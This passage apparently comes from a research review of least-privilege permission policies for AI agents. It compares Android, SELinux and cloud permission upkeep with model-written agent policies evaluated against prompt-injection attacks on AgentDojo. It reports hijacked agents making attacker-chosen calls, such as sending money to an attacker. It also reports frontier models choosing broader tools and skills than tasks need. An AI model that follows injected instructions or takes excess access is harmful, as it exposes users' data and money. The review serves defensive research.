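Fixed policies, standing rules and server manifests depend on people to keep them correct, and supporters of generated policies doubt that people can. Tsai and Bagdasarian used a language model because they considered it impractical for experts to write a policy for every request, and Parkinson and colleagues say that least privilege is rarely achieved in practice, even outside AI. Supporters of fixed rules can answer that phones and servers have used human-written permissions for many years.

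Agent policies are too new to have a long record, but Android, SELinux and cloud services do. In each of them, people have three jobs:

- **Writing** the first policy.
- **Repairing** it after it blocks something legitimate.
- **Removing** permissions that are no longer needed.

People get much better feedback on granting needed permissions than on removing unnecessary ones. When a permission is missing, something stops working and somebody notices, but an unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble until an attacker uses it.

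### Android developers

In early versions of Android, a developer listed the permissions an app needed in a manifest, and the user accepted the whole list before installing the app. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, such as those for taking pictures or reading the user's contacts.

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) measured how often developers requested more permissions than their apps needed. The researchers' program, Stowaway, finds the system functions an app calls and compares the permissions those functions need with the ones the app requests in its manifest. To build it, they first had to work out which functions needed which permissions. Android's documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 functions, while their tests found 1,259 functions that required one.

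Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) for requesting at least one unnecessary permission. When the researchers checked another 40 apps by hand, they confirmed 17 of the 18 that Stowaway had flagged. Most developers made only small errors. Among the apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% of those with unnecessary permissions had just one, and 94% had four or fewer.

Many of the mistakes came from confusion about how the system worked. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's built-in camera app, which has its own permission. Some developers mixed up two network permissions with similar names, and others copied bad advice from message boards. Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions on purpose, because Android would not update an app automatically if the new version requested more permissions.

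Felt and colleagues conclude that developers were trying to follow least privilege, and that better documentation would prevent many of the errors. Their results don't support the claim that people cannot write permissions at all. But these developers knew their own code and chose from a fixed list, which made the job fairly easy.

Missing permissions were also easy to fix, because an app that lacks one usually fails during testing and the developer can add a line to the manifest. But a developer who doesn't know why the app is failing may try several permissions and leave them all in, including ones the app doesn't need.

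Developers did less well at removing permissions they no longer needed. Some released apps still had a permission to simulate the phone's location, which developers normally use only in testing. Another 8% of the apps with unnecessary permissions requested location permissions that Android had retired in 2008. All but one of these apps required a version of Android that no longer had those permissions.

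Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012), in *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, followed 237 popular apps for at least three years. Developers added permissions 857 times and removed them 183 times. Updates to Android itself accounted for less than 2% of these changes. An added permission may support a new feature, so the researchers also ran Stowaway on every version to find unnecessary permissions. They found that 19.6% of the apps acquired unnecessary permissions, 11.6% got rid of them, and another 25.2% had some throughout. The share of apps with unnecessary permissions therefore rose from 36.8% to 44.8%.

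Part of that rise may come from the measuring tool, Stowaway, which Felt and colleagues had built for Android 2.2. Some of the apps were written for later versions. One of the permissions that apps that became over-privileged most often added was for near-field communication, which Android introduced after version 2.2. If nobody had updated Stowaway, it would have flagged this permission as unnecessary even in apps that needed it. The count of additions and removals doesn't depend on Stowaway, but it doesn't measure how many of the permissions that apps kept were still useful.

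### Android users

Users only had to accept or reject the developer's list of permissions, but few read it. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had installed apps on their own before, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it.

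The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions. Each respondent answered three multiple-choice questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. Only eight of 302 respondents got all three right. Overall, 21% of the answers were correct, and 53% contained at least one correct option. Android's wording caused some of the errors, because it listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents correctly chose phone calls, but 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

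Since Android 6.0, apps have asked for each sensitive permission while running, usually when they first need it. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of requests and, when asked immediately afterwards, were comfortable with 90% of those grants. When asked at the end of the study how they would feel about particular apps having particular data, they were not at all comfortable in 29% of cases. The two results are not directly comparable, because the final questions included apps from before the study and didn't mention that the apps already had this access.

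Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions over 30 days each. Participants refused 16.7% of requests. Their answers suggest that they weren't just approving requests out of habit. They refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. The most common reason for granting a permission was wanting to use a feature that needed it.

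Participants also refused fewer requests when the app explained them, 7.1% compared with 15.4% without an explanation. This doesn't show that explanations improve decisions. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant share of the explanations gave the wrong purpose. An agent could likewise win approval by explaining why it needs a permission, even if the explanation is wrong.

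Users can easily reverse a refusal by granting the permission later in the phone's settings, and participants gave this as a reason for 27% of refusals. Withdrawals of permissions were rarer, at fewer than one per person over the month. Only 8% of all decisions were made in the settings, and 40% of those were withdrawals, or roughly 1,150 in total.

Android's designers have since reduced the need for users to remove permissions. Participants would have preferred a temporary grant in 24% of the cases where they gave permission. Android 10 added an option to share location only while an app is in use, and participants with that version chose it for two thirds of their location grants. Android 11 added one-time permission for location, the microphone and the camera, which expires by itself so that the user doesn't have to remember to withdraw it.

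### SELinux: many small rules

SELinux is an access-control system in the Linux kernel, and its policies are far more detailed than an Android manifest. Android adopted it in 2013, in a version called SEAndroid. Im, Chen and Wallach (2018), in *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution*, give this example of a rule:

```
allow appdomain zygote_tmpfs:file read
```

It has four parts:

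- `appdomain` is the subject, in this case all apps.
- `zygote_tmpfs` is the type of the object. Here it covers temporary files created by a system process called zygote.
- `file` is the class of the object, as opposed to, say, a directory or a network socket.
- `read` is the permitted operation.

The kernel blocks any access that no rule allows. Policy authors can also write "neverallow" rules, which make the policy compiler report an error if another rule allows something they meant to rule out. Neverallow rules have no effect while the phone is running.

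A strict SELinux policy confines every program, so someone has to write rules for everything each program does. A targeted policy confines only selected programs, typically network services that outsiders can reach, and leaves most others almost unrestricted. The Linux distribution Fedora began with a strict policy in 2004 but switched to a targeted one later that year because the strict rules disrupted too much ordinary use.

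Google's engineers similarly loosened Android's policy while developing it. In a single change, one of them assigned everything to a domain called "unconfineddomain", which allowed virtually any access. The engineer wrote that this would prevent the base policy from blocking anything and that Google would tighten the rules over time. Im and colleagues found no fuller public explanation.

The change shows why the length of a policy is a poor guide to its strictness. Im and colleagues count "boxes", each a combination of subject, object type, class and operation. The change cut the number of rules from about 1,000 to 200 but increased the number of allowed boxes more than tenfold, from 214,000 to 2,315,000.

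### Turning denials into permissions

Developers often repair SELinux policies with a tool called audit2allow, which turns records of blocked accesses into rules that allow them. Suppose a phone maker adds a camera service that has to read a calibration file:

1. The service tries to read the file. SELinux blocks it and logs the service's domain, the file's type and the attempted operation.
2. A developer runs audit2allow on the log. It produces a rule that allows this domain to read files of this type.
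3. The developer adds the rule to the policy, and the camera works.

The new rule applies to every file of that type. If nobody has given the calibration file its own type, it has a general default type, and the camera service can now read other files of that type too. A careful developer would create a new type for the calibration file and allow access only to that, but this takes more work and doesn't make the camera work any better.

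The log also can't show whether SELinux should have blocked the access. If the camera service had tried to read a private file because of a bug or an attack, audit2allow would have produced a rule permitting that too. Im and colleagues say the practice is common and tends to create messy policies.

### What phone makers added

Google writes the base policy, and phone makers add rules for their own hardware and software. *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015) found that few did so in Android 4.3 and 4.4. Android 5.0 then required all phone makers to write complete rules for their own services. Many found this difficult, and pressure to release phones quickly contributed to mistakes and potential vulnerabilities.

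*SELint* (2016), which presents a tool for checking these policies, describes errors common to many manufacturers. They left default types in place, which the researchers take as a sign that they used audit2allow or similar tools. Some granted extra permissions to `untrusted_app`, the domain for apps from outside developers. Many policies also contained rules that seemed to have no effect, possibly because nobody deleted them once they were no longer needed.

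*SEPAL* (2021) used machine learning to search about 3.5 million elementary rules from 70 manufacturers and found 7,111 distinct additions that could weaken Google's policy. Some gave untrusted software too much access or misused the groupings that let one rule cover many types. Others were left over from debugging or from older versions of Android. Even Samsung and Huawei had trouble keeping up with changes to Google's policy.

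These rules were a small fraction of the total, but an attacker may need only one. The researchers exploited such rules to take control of a phone's screen-lock password and to use a camera without requesting permission. The manufacturers acknowledged both problems.

Removing old rules becomes harder as a policy grows, because several rules can allow the same box. Deleting one of them may change nothing, so an engineer who wants to withdraw a permission has to find every rule that grants it. By July 2017, Android's policy covered 91 classes and 1,603 kinds of operation. The number of boxes grew roughly exponentially from 2012 to 2018, except between mid-2013 and mid-2015, though much of this may reflect the growth of Android itself.

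Even so, SELinux protects billions of Android phones. Its history suggests that people can maintain detailed policies, though doing so takes a lot of work. The manufacturers' errors also suggest that success depends on who writes the rules, since the manufacturers were adding theirs to a complicated policy that another company kept changing.

### Unused permissions in the cloud

Companies that use cloud services give permissions to identities, which are accounts for people or programs. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis of several cloud services in which identities used only 1% of their permissions. Vendors that sell tools for managing permissions benefit from such alarming figures. The percentage also depends on how the vendor counts permissions. An identity that uses ten of the 1,000 permissions in its role counts as using 1%, even if most of the other 990 are harmless.

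They also cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow is an automated job, such as testing new code when a developer uploads it. A share this high is probably due more to broad default settings than to individual misjudgements. By comparison, about a third of Android apps had more permissions than they needed when developers had to name each permission themselves.

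Broad roles and defaults make the first policy easy to write and reduce the need for repairs, because they seldom block anything. But they also grant excess permissions that somebody should later remove. According to research that Parkinson and colleagues cite, these permissions persist because the people who hold them never use most of them. The people who do the daily work therefore have no reason to complain about them.

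### Policies from access logs

One way to reduce excess permissions is to derive a policy from what an identity has actually done:

1. The identity works under a broad policy while the system logs each call.
2. A program lists the actions and resources in the log.
3. It writes a policy that allows only those, perhaps combining similar entries into a pattern.
4. An administrator reviews the new policy and replaces the old one.

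This makes writing and removal easier, but the log may not contain rare actions that are still needed. If an action happens at random times, on average λ times a day, the probability that it doesn't appear in a log covering T days is

P(missing) = e^(−λT)

Suppose an identity has to restore a backup about once a year. The chance that a log misses this action is e^(−90/365), or 78%, if the log covers 90 days, 37% if it covers a year, and 5% if it covers three years. If the identity has ten such duties, a 90-day log will miss about eight of them on average.

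Actions missing from the log can be the worst ones to block, because some of them, such as restoring a backup, are needed when something has already gone wrong. A longer log includes more of these actions, but a policy based on it also keeps permissions for work that ended long ago. An administrator can keep emergency actions in the policy or make them available on approval, but somebody has to know about them, since they aren't in the log.

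Logs can also contain actions that should never be allowed. If an attacker used the account during the recording period, or an employee took an unsafe shortcut, a policy generated from the logs will permit the same thing again. A person still has to decide which logged actions were legitimate.

For a general-purpose agent, past behaviour is an even weaker guide. If the agent has summarized an inbox on some days and paid invoices on others, a fixed policy based on its log would allow it to make payments whenever it summarizes an inbox, and would block the first request of a new kind. ActGov's policies, which a model drafted from recorded tasks, similarly blocked most of the work in a different test set.

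### How far the comparison with agents goes

Android apps have a more stable purpose than general-purpose agents. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses GitHub's MCP server. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

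A read-only token for that repository would suit this request. But the next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. The user can issue a new token each time or keep the broad one. Judging by how rarely people revoke permissions on their phones, many would probably keep the broad one.

This example covers one server and one illustrative task, so it doesn't show how many excess permissions agents typically have. Yan collected a larger sample of 538 tools from 36 MCP servers, an average of about 15 per server, but studied what the tools can do rather than which ones a given task needs. SkillScope and MiniScope come closer to measuring excess by counting over-privileged skills and chatbot connectors, respectively, but neither count shows how permissions change over months.

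An agent's tools can also change more abruptly than Android did. Agents can discover new tools while running, and no central authority checks whether a tool's description is accurate. Platform changes seldom forced developers to change permissions in the apps that Wei and colleagues followed, but whoever maintains an agent policy may have to respond whenever any of several server providers adds or renames a tool.

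However, today's policy authors have help that Android developers lacked in 2011. Many of the errors that Felt and colleagues found came from missing or confusing documentation. A language model can read the documentation for every tool and draft the rules, while ordinary code can check that each rule refers to a real tool and argument. Teams can also partly automate removing unneeded permissions, using a program like Stowaway to compare permissions with what the software uses.

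A model may also be able to learn from a user's decisions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 Android users for an average of 32 days each. Their phones occasionally asked whether they would have allowed an app's latest access to sensitive data. They would have blocked 60% of these accesses, a much higher share than people refuse in ordinary prompts. One likely reason is that ordinary prompts appear only at the first use, while the study also asked about later accesses, including those by apps running in the background.

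Android's method of asking once and reusing the answer matched participants' responses 84% of the time. A model that also used their past decisions and the circumstances, such as whether the app was visible on the screen, matched them 96.8% of the time. It still asked the user when its prediction was uncertain. The study covered only ten kinds of phone permission, and an agent's actions vary far more. But it supports the idea that people can give useful answers about individual cases even if they don't write good general rules. Participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask", so they seem to have preferred deciding case by case.

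### Which work remains with a per-task policy

With per-task policies, people mostly don't have to remove old permissions, because the system discards each policy when its task is finished. The model writes the policy, but people may still have to maintain what it depends on, such as the list of trusted data sources and the access tokens that tool servers hold. If the GitHub server keeps its broad token, an attacker who gets around the enforcer can still reach every repository.

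Repairing a policy is the least certain part. When a per-task policy blocks a necessary call, a model may propose an expansion and ask the user to approve it. As with audit2allow, a denial leads to a new permission, and the person involved mainly wants the task to continue. But the model can take the user's request into account, whereas audit2allow uses only the blocked access, so the model could propose a rule for just the one file the task needs. A mistake would also last only until the end of the task, while a careless SELinux rule may stay in a phone's policy for years.

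For an agent with a fixed purpose, such as an airline's customer service agent, the comparison with Android developers is much closer. The agent's developers can write one policy, test it and correct it over time. Android's history suggests that they could get close to the right permissions but would need a regular process for removing old ones.

### A study that could settle the question

Existing tests of agent policies run a set of tasks once, so they measure the first policy and provide little evidence about upkeep. A better study would follow working agents for at least a year, to cover annual tasks and many tool updates. It should include both fixed-purpose agents and general assistants, since their upkeep may differ.

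Researchers could randomly assign comparable teams to one of three arrangements: a fixed policy written by people, a fixed policy that a model drafts and people review, and per-task policies written by a model. All teams would use the same enforcer and the same kinds of tools. The researchers would then measure each burden separately:

- **Writing:** the hours people spend before the agent can start work, including the time they spend reviewing drafts and preparing labels or lists of trusted sources.
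- **Repair:** how often the policy blocks legitimate calls, how long the correction takes, and how much more it allows than the call that failed. For policies in a limited language such as Progent's, a solver could find examples of the extra calls.
- **Removal:** how many permissions are no longer needed each month. People who know the work would have to judge this, because a log can't distinguish a rare duty from an obsolete one.

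Every month, the researchers would also test the current policies against attacks on a copy of the system. They would assume that the attacker controls the agent, as Tiffany and colleagues do. Otherwise, if the agent got better at resisting attacks, that could hide a policy that is becoming looser. They would report results separately for tasks that occur once or twice a year, since a good average could hide their failure.

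If human-written policies let through no more attacks after a year than at the start, and the hours spent on them stayed manageable, that would show that people can maintain permissions for those agents. If each repair made the policies broader and unneeded permissions accumulated, the policies would have followed the same pattern as phone makers' SELinux rules. Generated policies would have to pass a similar test. If people spent as much time correcting them and answering approval questions as other teams spent on fixed rules, using a model to generate policies would not have reduced the work.

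## Do model-written policies fit the task?

Generated policies save people work only if the model grants the permissions a task needs and few others. Researchers disagree about how well models do this. Sapien's policies, which nobody reviewed, ruled out at least 93% of the attacks on AgentDojo, and agents completed at most five fewer of its 97 tasks. Xu and colleagues, who designed CapLite, tested four other systems and concluded that small models cannot be trusted to write their own defences. The two groups used different models and policy languages and counted different things as errors.

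### Scoring one policy on both errors

A policy can be over-permissive and over-restrictive at the same time. In one AgentDojo task, a user asks a banking agent to read landlord-notices.txt and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The file says that the rent will rise by 100. The agent has to read the file, list the scheduled payments, and change the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. Suppose a model writes this policy for the task:

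```
allow read_file
allow update_scheduled_transaction
```

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, propose a score for each kind of error. Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that the policy allows. Leakage measures the unneeded calls it allows, weighted by the harm they could do:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls tested

A harmless read has a weight of 1. A reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3, an irreversible one that affects only the user 9, and an irreversible one that affects other people or money 27. The table applies these weights to a small, invented selection of calls:

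| Call | Needed? | Weight | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read landlord-notices.txt | Yes | – | Allows |
| List scheduled payments | Yes | – | Blocks |
| Change the rent to 1,200 | Yes | – | Allows |
| Read address-change.txt | No | 1 | Allows |
| Check the balance | No | 1 | Blocks |
| Change the amount of another scheduled payment | No | 3 | Allows |
| Send money to an attacker | No | 27 | Blocks |

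The policy allows two of the three needed calls, so its sufficiency is 67%. The task will probably fail, because the agent can't look up which payment is the rent. The unneeded calls it allows have a combined weight of 4 out of 32, so its leakage is 12.5%. If the policy had allowed only the transfer to the attacker, its leakage would have been 84%.

Neither score means much alone, since a policy that blocks everything has no leakage and one that allows everything has full sufficiency.

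### How much five defences leave open

Ajar generates such calls automatically from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. It replays a task's correct solution up to some point, gives the defence one possible next call, and records whether the defence allows it. These next calls include calls to tools the task doesn't use, calls to the right tools with wrong arguments, and the calls that AgentDojo's attackers want. The agent never runs, so a loose policy can't appear strict just because the agent resists injections.

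This produced 10,471 tests. AgentDojo's checks confirm the correct answer for only 27% of them, and the answers for the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. For example, if an agent could reach the goal with a tool that the reference solution doesn't use, Ajar would still count that tool as unneeded.

Two of the five defences, Progent and AC4A, have a model write a policy. CaMeL has the model write a program, then checks the program's data flows. Claude Code's auto mode and Permission Assistant have a model judge each call. Permission Assistant, by Wu and colleagues, predicts a user's decisions, but here it ran without any user history. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, along with those of two reference policies that Sharma and colleagues derived from the correct solutions.

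| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Attacks allowed | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| Reference: right tools, any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not tested |
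| Reference: right tools, exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not tested |

An attack counts as allowed if the defence permits every call the attack needs. The first reference policy is an error-free allowlist, but it still allows 16% of the attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found a similar share in AgentDojo, where the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack in 17% of cases. A better model can't block these attacks unless the policy language can restrict the arguments of calls.

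Progent and AC4A had similar leakage, but agents completed 87.6% of the tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. A tight policy therefore does not necessarily prevent more work than a loose one. The differences in leakage among the first four defences are too small to rank them, since AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% when Sharma and colleagues ran it three times on identical input. Only auto mode was clearly looser, and its results cover only the calls that its agent could be induced to make.

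The rent task is an example of this leakage. Progent and AC4A allowed the agent to change the rent to the correct amount, 1,200, but also to 0 or 0.01. CaMeL blocked all three amounts. Permission Assistant and auto mode allowed only 1,200, but the wrong amounts were easy to reject because they are implausible rents. A plausible wrong amount, such as 1,250, would have been a harder test.

Progent's leakage also depends on when it is measured. Sharma and colleagues got the 10.3% in the table by scoring each call at the earliest point where Ajar offered it, before Progent had tightened its policy much. Across all points in the task, leakage was only 3.4%. When they stopped Progent from revising its first policy, the 10.3% rose to 16%, while sufficiency hardly changed. The model evidently wrote tighter rules once it had seen some of the data.

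They then gave the same jobs to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and sufficiency fell for all four defences they tested with it. Progent's sufficiency fell from 90.2% to 85.9%, and its leakage rose to 13.1%. Agents using Progent had a task completion rate 5.2 percentage points lower than with no defence. The agent ran on the same model in both Progent tests, so the extra failures came from the policies.

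### Policies written by small models

Xu and colleagues tested the four other defences on the same 15 open models used to test CapLite. Most of these models were small, and each one both ran the agent and wrote whatever the defence needed.

With Progent, attacks succeeded 676 times in 13,935 attempts, on 14 of the 15 models, compared with 2,322 times without a defence. Progent also reduced average utility from 59.4% to 43.8% when there were no attacks. The policies were therefore too loose for some calls and too tight for others. During the attacks, they blocked between 25% and 77% of agents' attempted write calls, depending on the model. Some of those calls were the attacker's, so the loss of utility without attacks is better evidence that the policies were too tight.

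Results varied widely by model. Progent cut the number of successful attacks from 131 to 5 on Ministral-3-8B, but on Llama-3.1-8B the number rose from 33 to 38. Gemma-4-E2B was the only model with no successful attacks under Progent, and it had only six without it.

Two other defences also depend on the model to decide what is allowed. IPIGuard, which plans a graph of tool calls before the agent reads any data, let through 435 attacks, and DRIFT let through 214. On four models, DRIFT stopped every attack, but those agents completed less than 10% of their tasks.

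CaMeL failed differently. Its developers wrote its rules about data, and the model wrote only the program that carries out the task. When the model made a mistake, the program usually didn't run. Only 20 attacks succeeded, but utility averaged 24.9%, and one model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

### Why larger models did not do better

Xu and colleagues compared models of different sizes in two families, Qwen3 and Gemma-4. In both, attacks succeeded more often against the larger models, even with Progent in place. The table shows how many of the 929 attacks succeeded, and the models' utility without attacks.

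| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, Progent | Utility, undefended | Utility, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63 | 28 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 115 | 37 | 33.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 181 | 40 | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 278 | 132 | 66.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6 | 0 | 38.1% | 21.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 75 | 18 | 49.5% | 35.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 357 | 118 | 81.4% | 72.2% |

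Progent reduced successful attacks by 56% on the smallest Qwen3 model, 78% on the 8-billion-parameter model and only 53% on the largest. Larger models are better at carrying out instructions, including the attacker's, so the model-written policies had more attacks to stop, and they didn't improve enough to make up for this.

The larger models' policies interfered less with legitimate work. Under Progent, the smallest Qwen3 model kept 77% of its utility and the largest kept 92%. For Gemma-4, the share rose from 57% for the smallest model to 89% for the largest. The larger models may have written more accurate policies, or just more permissive ones, which would also explain why so many attacks got through. Attack success rates can't show which explanation is right, because they also depend on the agent's behaviour. Ajar's method could, but nobody has applied it to these models.

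### Ten frontier models choosing skills and tools

Frontier models also take more access than they need when nobody tells them not to. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) tested ten of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on requests involving email, online shopping and files. Each skill and tool had one of five privilege levels, which the models couldn't see. The broader options were often more convenient. For example, a narrow tool might require a folder name, while a broad one could act on everything without further details.

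In the first test, each model chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. Depending on the model, between 35.5% and 52.7% of the answers failed, almost all because the chosen skill was broader than necessary. In the second test, each model received a skill's full instructions, including their limits, and chose tools for 1,543 requests. Between 43.8% and 61.2% of the answers, again depending on the model, included a tool outside the smallest adequate set.

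The wording of the request strongly affected how often models failed the skill test. They failed between 3.3% and 16.7% of the time when the request made the necessary access nearly explicit, but at least 75% of the time when it suggested a wider scope than the task required. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini on every kind of request, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most of them.

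In the tool test, between 17% and 29% of the answers left out a necessary tool. This is the share that remains after subtracting the correct answers and the failures that Li and colleagues counted. They state that the models almost never failed by being too cautious, but their failure rate doesn't include these answers. The models were sometimes too permissive and sometimes too cautious, as were the small models that wrote policies for Progent.

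FORTIS is only indirect evidence about policy writing. The models were choosing tools for their own use, and the skill test didn't tell them to keep access to a minimum, an instruction that policy generators usually receive. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, which tests policy writing more directly. For each of its 120 terminal tasks, a model writes a policy that specifies which files an agent may read, change or execute. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) reports that frontier models both withheld some access that these tasks needed and granted some that they didn't need.

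### Training for least privilege

Tu and Tu tried to correct the tendency through training. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, 1,500 tasks involving a terminal and tool servers, with eight attempts at each. They rated every action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk: changing data, running code, reaching outside systems, reading secrets, affecting many items, and making persistent changes. If z is the highest rating for each risk during an attempt and z_req is the level the task requires, the excess is

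Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

computed separately for each risk. The model earned reward for completing the task and gathering evidence, and lost reward for excess access. Changing a file therefore cost nothing if the user had asked for the change, but counted against the model if the user only wanted a suggestion.

Training raised the share of attempts that succeeded without excess access ("safe successes") from 64.4% to 98.5% on 500 new tasks. Most of this gain came from completing more tasks. The trained model had 988 more safe successes in 2,896 attempts, while attempts with excess access fell by only 109, from 4.6% to 0.8%. These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two runs had safe success rates of about 86%, compared with 97.6% for the best.

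The improvement carried over only weakly to other researchers' tests. On the FORTIS tool requests that both versions answered in a usable format, excessive choices fell from 43.3% to 40.7%. On ToolPrivBench, which tests whether agents turn to a more powerful tool after a weaker one fails, the rate was about 45% before and after training. An instruction to use no more privilege than necessary lowered it to 41.2% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one.

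Tu and Tu then trained the model further on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. The excess rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% with the instruction. Training can therefore reduce excess access if the practice tasks resemble the later ones, which is hard to arrange for a general-purpose assistant. Nobody has shown that training a model to act with less access also teaches it to write tighter policies for another agent.

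### Valid policies that make wrong decisions

A generated policy can also fail because it contains errors in its code. Models now avoid most of these errors if they can use a validator, a program that checks a policy against the rules of its language. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had models write policies for 228 real applications on GitHub. These policies control what an application's users may do, not what an agent may do. The process has four steps:

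1. A program collects passages about permissions from the application's code, comments and documentation, but leaves out the developers' own policy.
2. A model writes a policy in Cedar, OpenFGA or Rego, three languages for access control.
3. The language's validator checks the policy, and a model repairs any errors it reports.
4. A different model reads the same passages and writes test requests, each with the decision it expects. The policy engine runs the tests.

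After repair, 99% to 100% of the policies were valid, whereas 40.6% to 55.7% of the policies developers had left in these repositories failed the same validators.

But a validator can't check whether a policy matches what the application's owners want. According to the documentation for one of the applications, a bookstore, customers need at least two years of membership to see premium offers, and nobody outside the United States may have access. The membership field is optional, so a Cedar policy must check that it exists before comparing it with two. If the model omits this check, the validator reports an error. If the model writes "one year" instead of "two", or omits the rule about location, the policy is still valid but gives access to people who shouldn't have it.

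The test requests can catch such mistakes. The policies made the expected decision in 98.2% to 99.6% of the tests for OpenFGA, 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego, so valid Rego policies disagreed with about one test in five. Some of these disagreements came from errors in the tests, since reviewers found that 91.5% to 96.9% of a sample of 390 tests were correct. A wrong policy that passes its tests is harder to detect. Both models read the same passages, so they could misread a rule in the same way and agree on the wrong decision, as Mostofa and colleagues acknowledge.

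### Why the studies reach different results

The choice of model explains part of the difference. With Progent, agents lost no tasks when Sonnet 5 wrote the policies, 5.2 percentage points of utility when Haiku 4.5 did, and an average of 15.6 points in the tests with 15 open models. The last figure isn't strictly comparable, because those models also ran the agents, but it is consistent with the weak results that DRIFT's developers got from Progent with GPT-4o-mini. The Qwen3 and Gemma-4 results show that the number of parameters alone is a poor predictor of how much utility is lost.

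The policy language also matters. Unlike a Progent policy, a Sapien policy can refer to data the agent hasn't read yet, such as the landlord's notice. Sapien's policies also ruled out more attacks than allowlists the same models wrote. The large gap between OpenFGA and Rego in Reparo's tests suggests that some languages are easier to use correctly, but each language was tested on its own set of applications, and some may have had simpler rules.

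The studies also differ in what they count as an error:

| Study | Policy or choice is too loose if | Policy or choice is too tight if |
|---|---|---|
| Sapien | A hijacked agent could carry out a listed attack | The agent completes fewer tasks |
| Ajar | It allows an unneeded call, weighted by harm | It blocks a needed call |
| CapLite's tests | An attack succeeds in an actual run | The agent completes fewer tasks |
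| FORTIS | It exceeds the smallest adequate choice | Not counted as a failure |
| Reparo | It allows a request that a test expects it to deny | It denies a request that a test expects it to allow |

Suppose a policy lets an agent read every file in a folder when the task needs only one. Sapien's measure doesn't count this unless a listed attack uses one of the other files. Ajar counts it as a small increase in leakage, while FORTIS would count a similar choice of tools as a complete failure. So the high failure rates in FORTIS don't contradict Sapien's results.

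Some tasks have no single best policy. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* found that about 30% to 33% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, had several minimal sets of permissions, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% of tasks using Google's services. Ranking permissions by level doesn't reliably show which set is better. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 functions and one that reaches 355.

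### A test that separates the causes

To find out which explanation matters most, researchers would have to change one factor at a time. Several models, from small to frontier, could write policies for the same tasks in each of several languages, and security engineers could write a comparison set. The same agent model would then carry out the tasks under every policy. The tasks should be at least as varied as Toolathlon's and include vague requests, since these caused most of the excess in FORTIS.

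People who know the tasks would label each call as necessary or unnecessary before seeing any policy, and would accept every reasonable way of doing the work. The researchers could then report leakage and sufficiency along with the number of tasks completed. Each model should write every policy several times, because Ajar's scores changed between identical runs.

The labels will contain mistakes, so the researchers should also check them by experiment. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for the rule files that coding agents read. A program removes one permission at a time and reruns the task. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. For an agent that handles email, the researchers would have to repeat this with different mailboxes, because one run may need a permission that another doesn't use.

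If frontier models' policies were about as tight as the engineers' and blocked no more work, that would support letting models write policies without review. If the scores depended mainly on the policy language, developers would gain more from a better language than from a larger model. If even the engineers' policies allowed unneeded tool calls when requests were vague, the user would have to supply the missing information.

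## Can an attacker influence a model-written policy?

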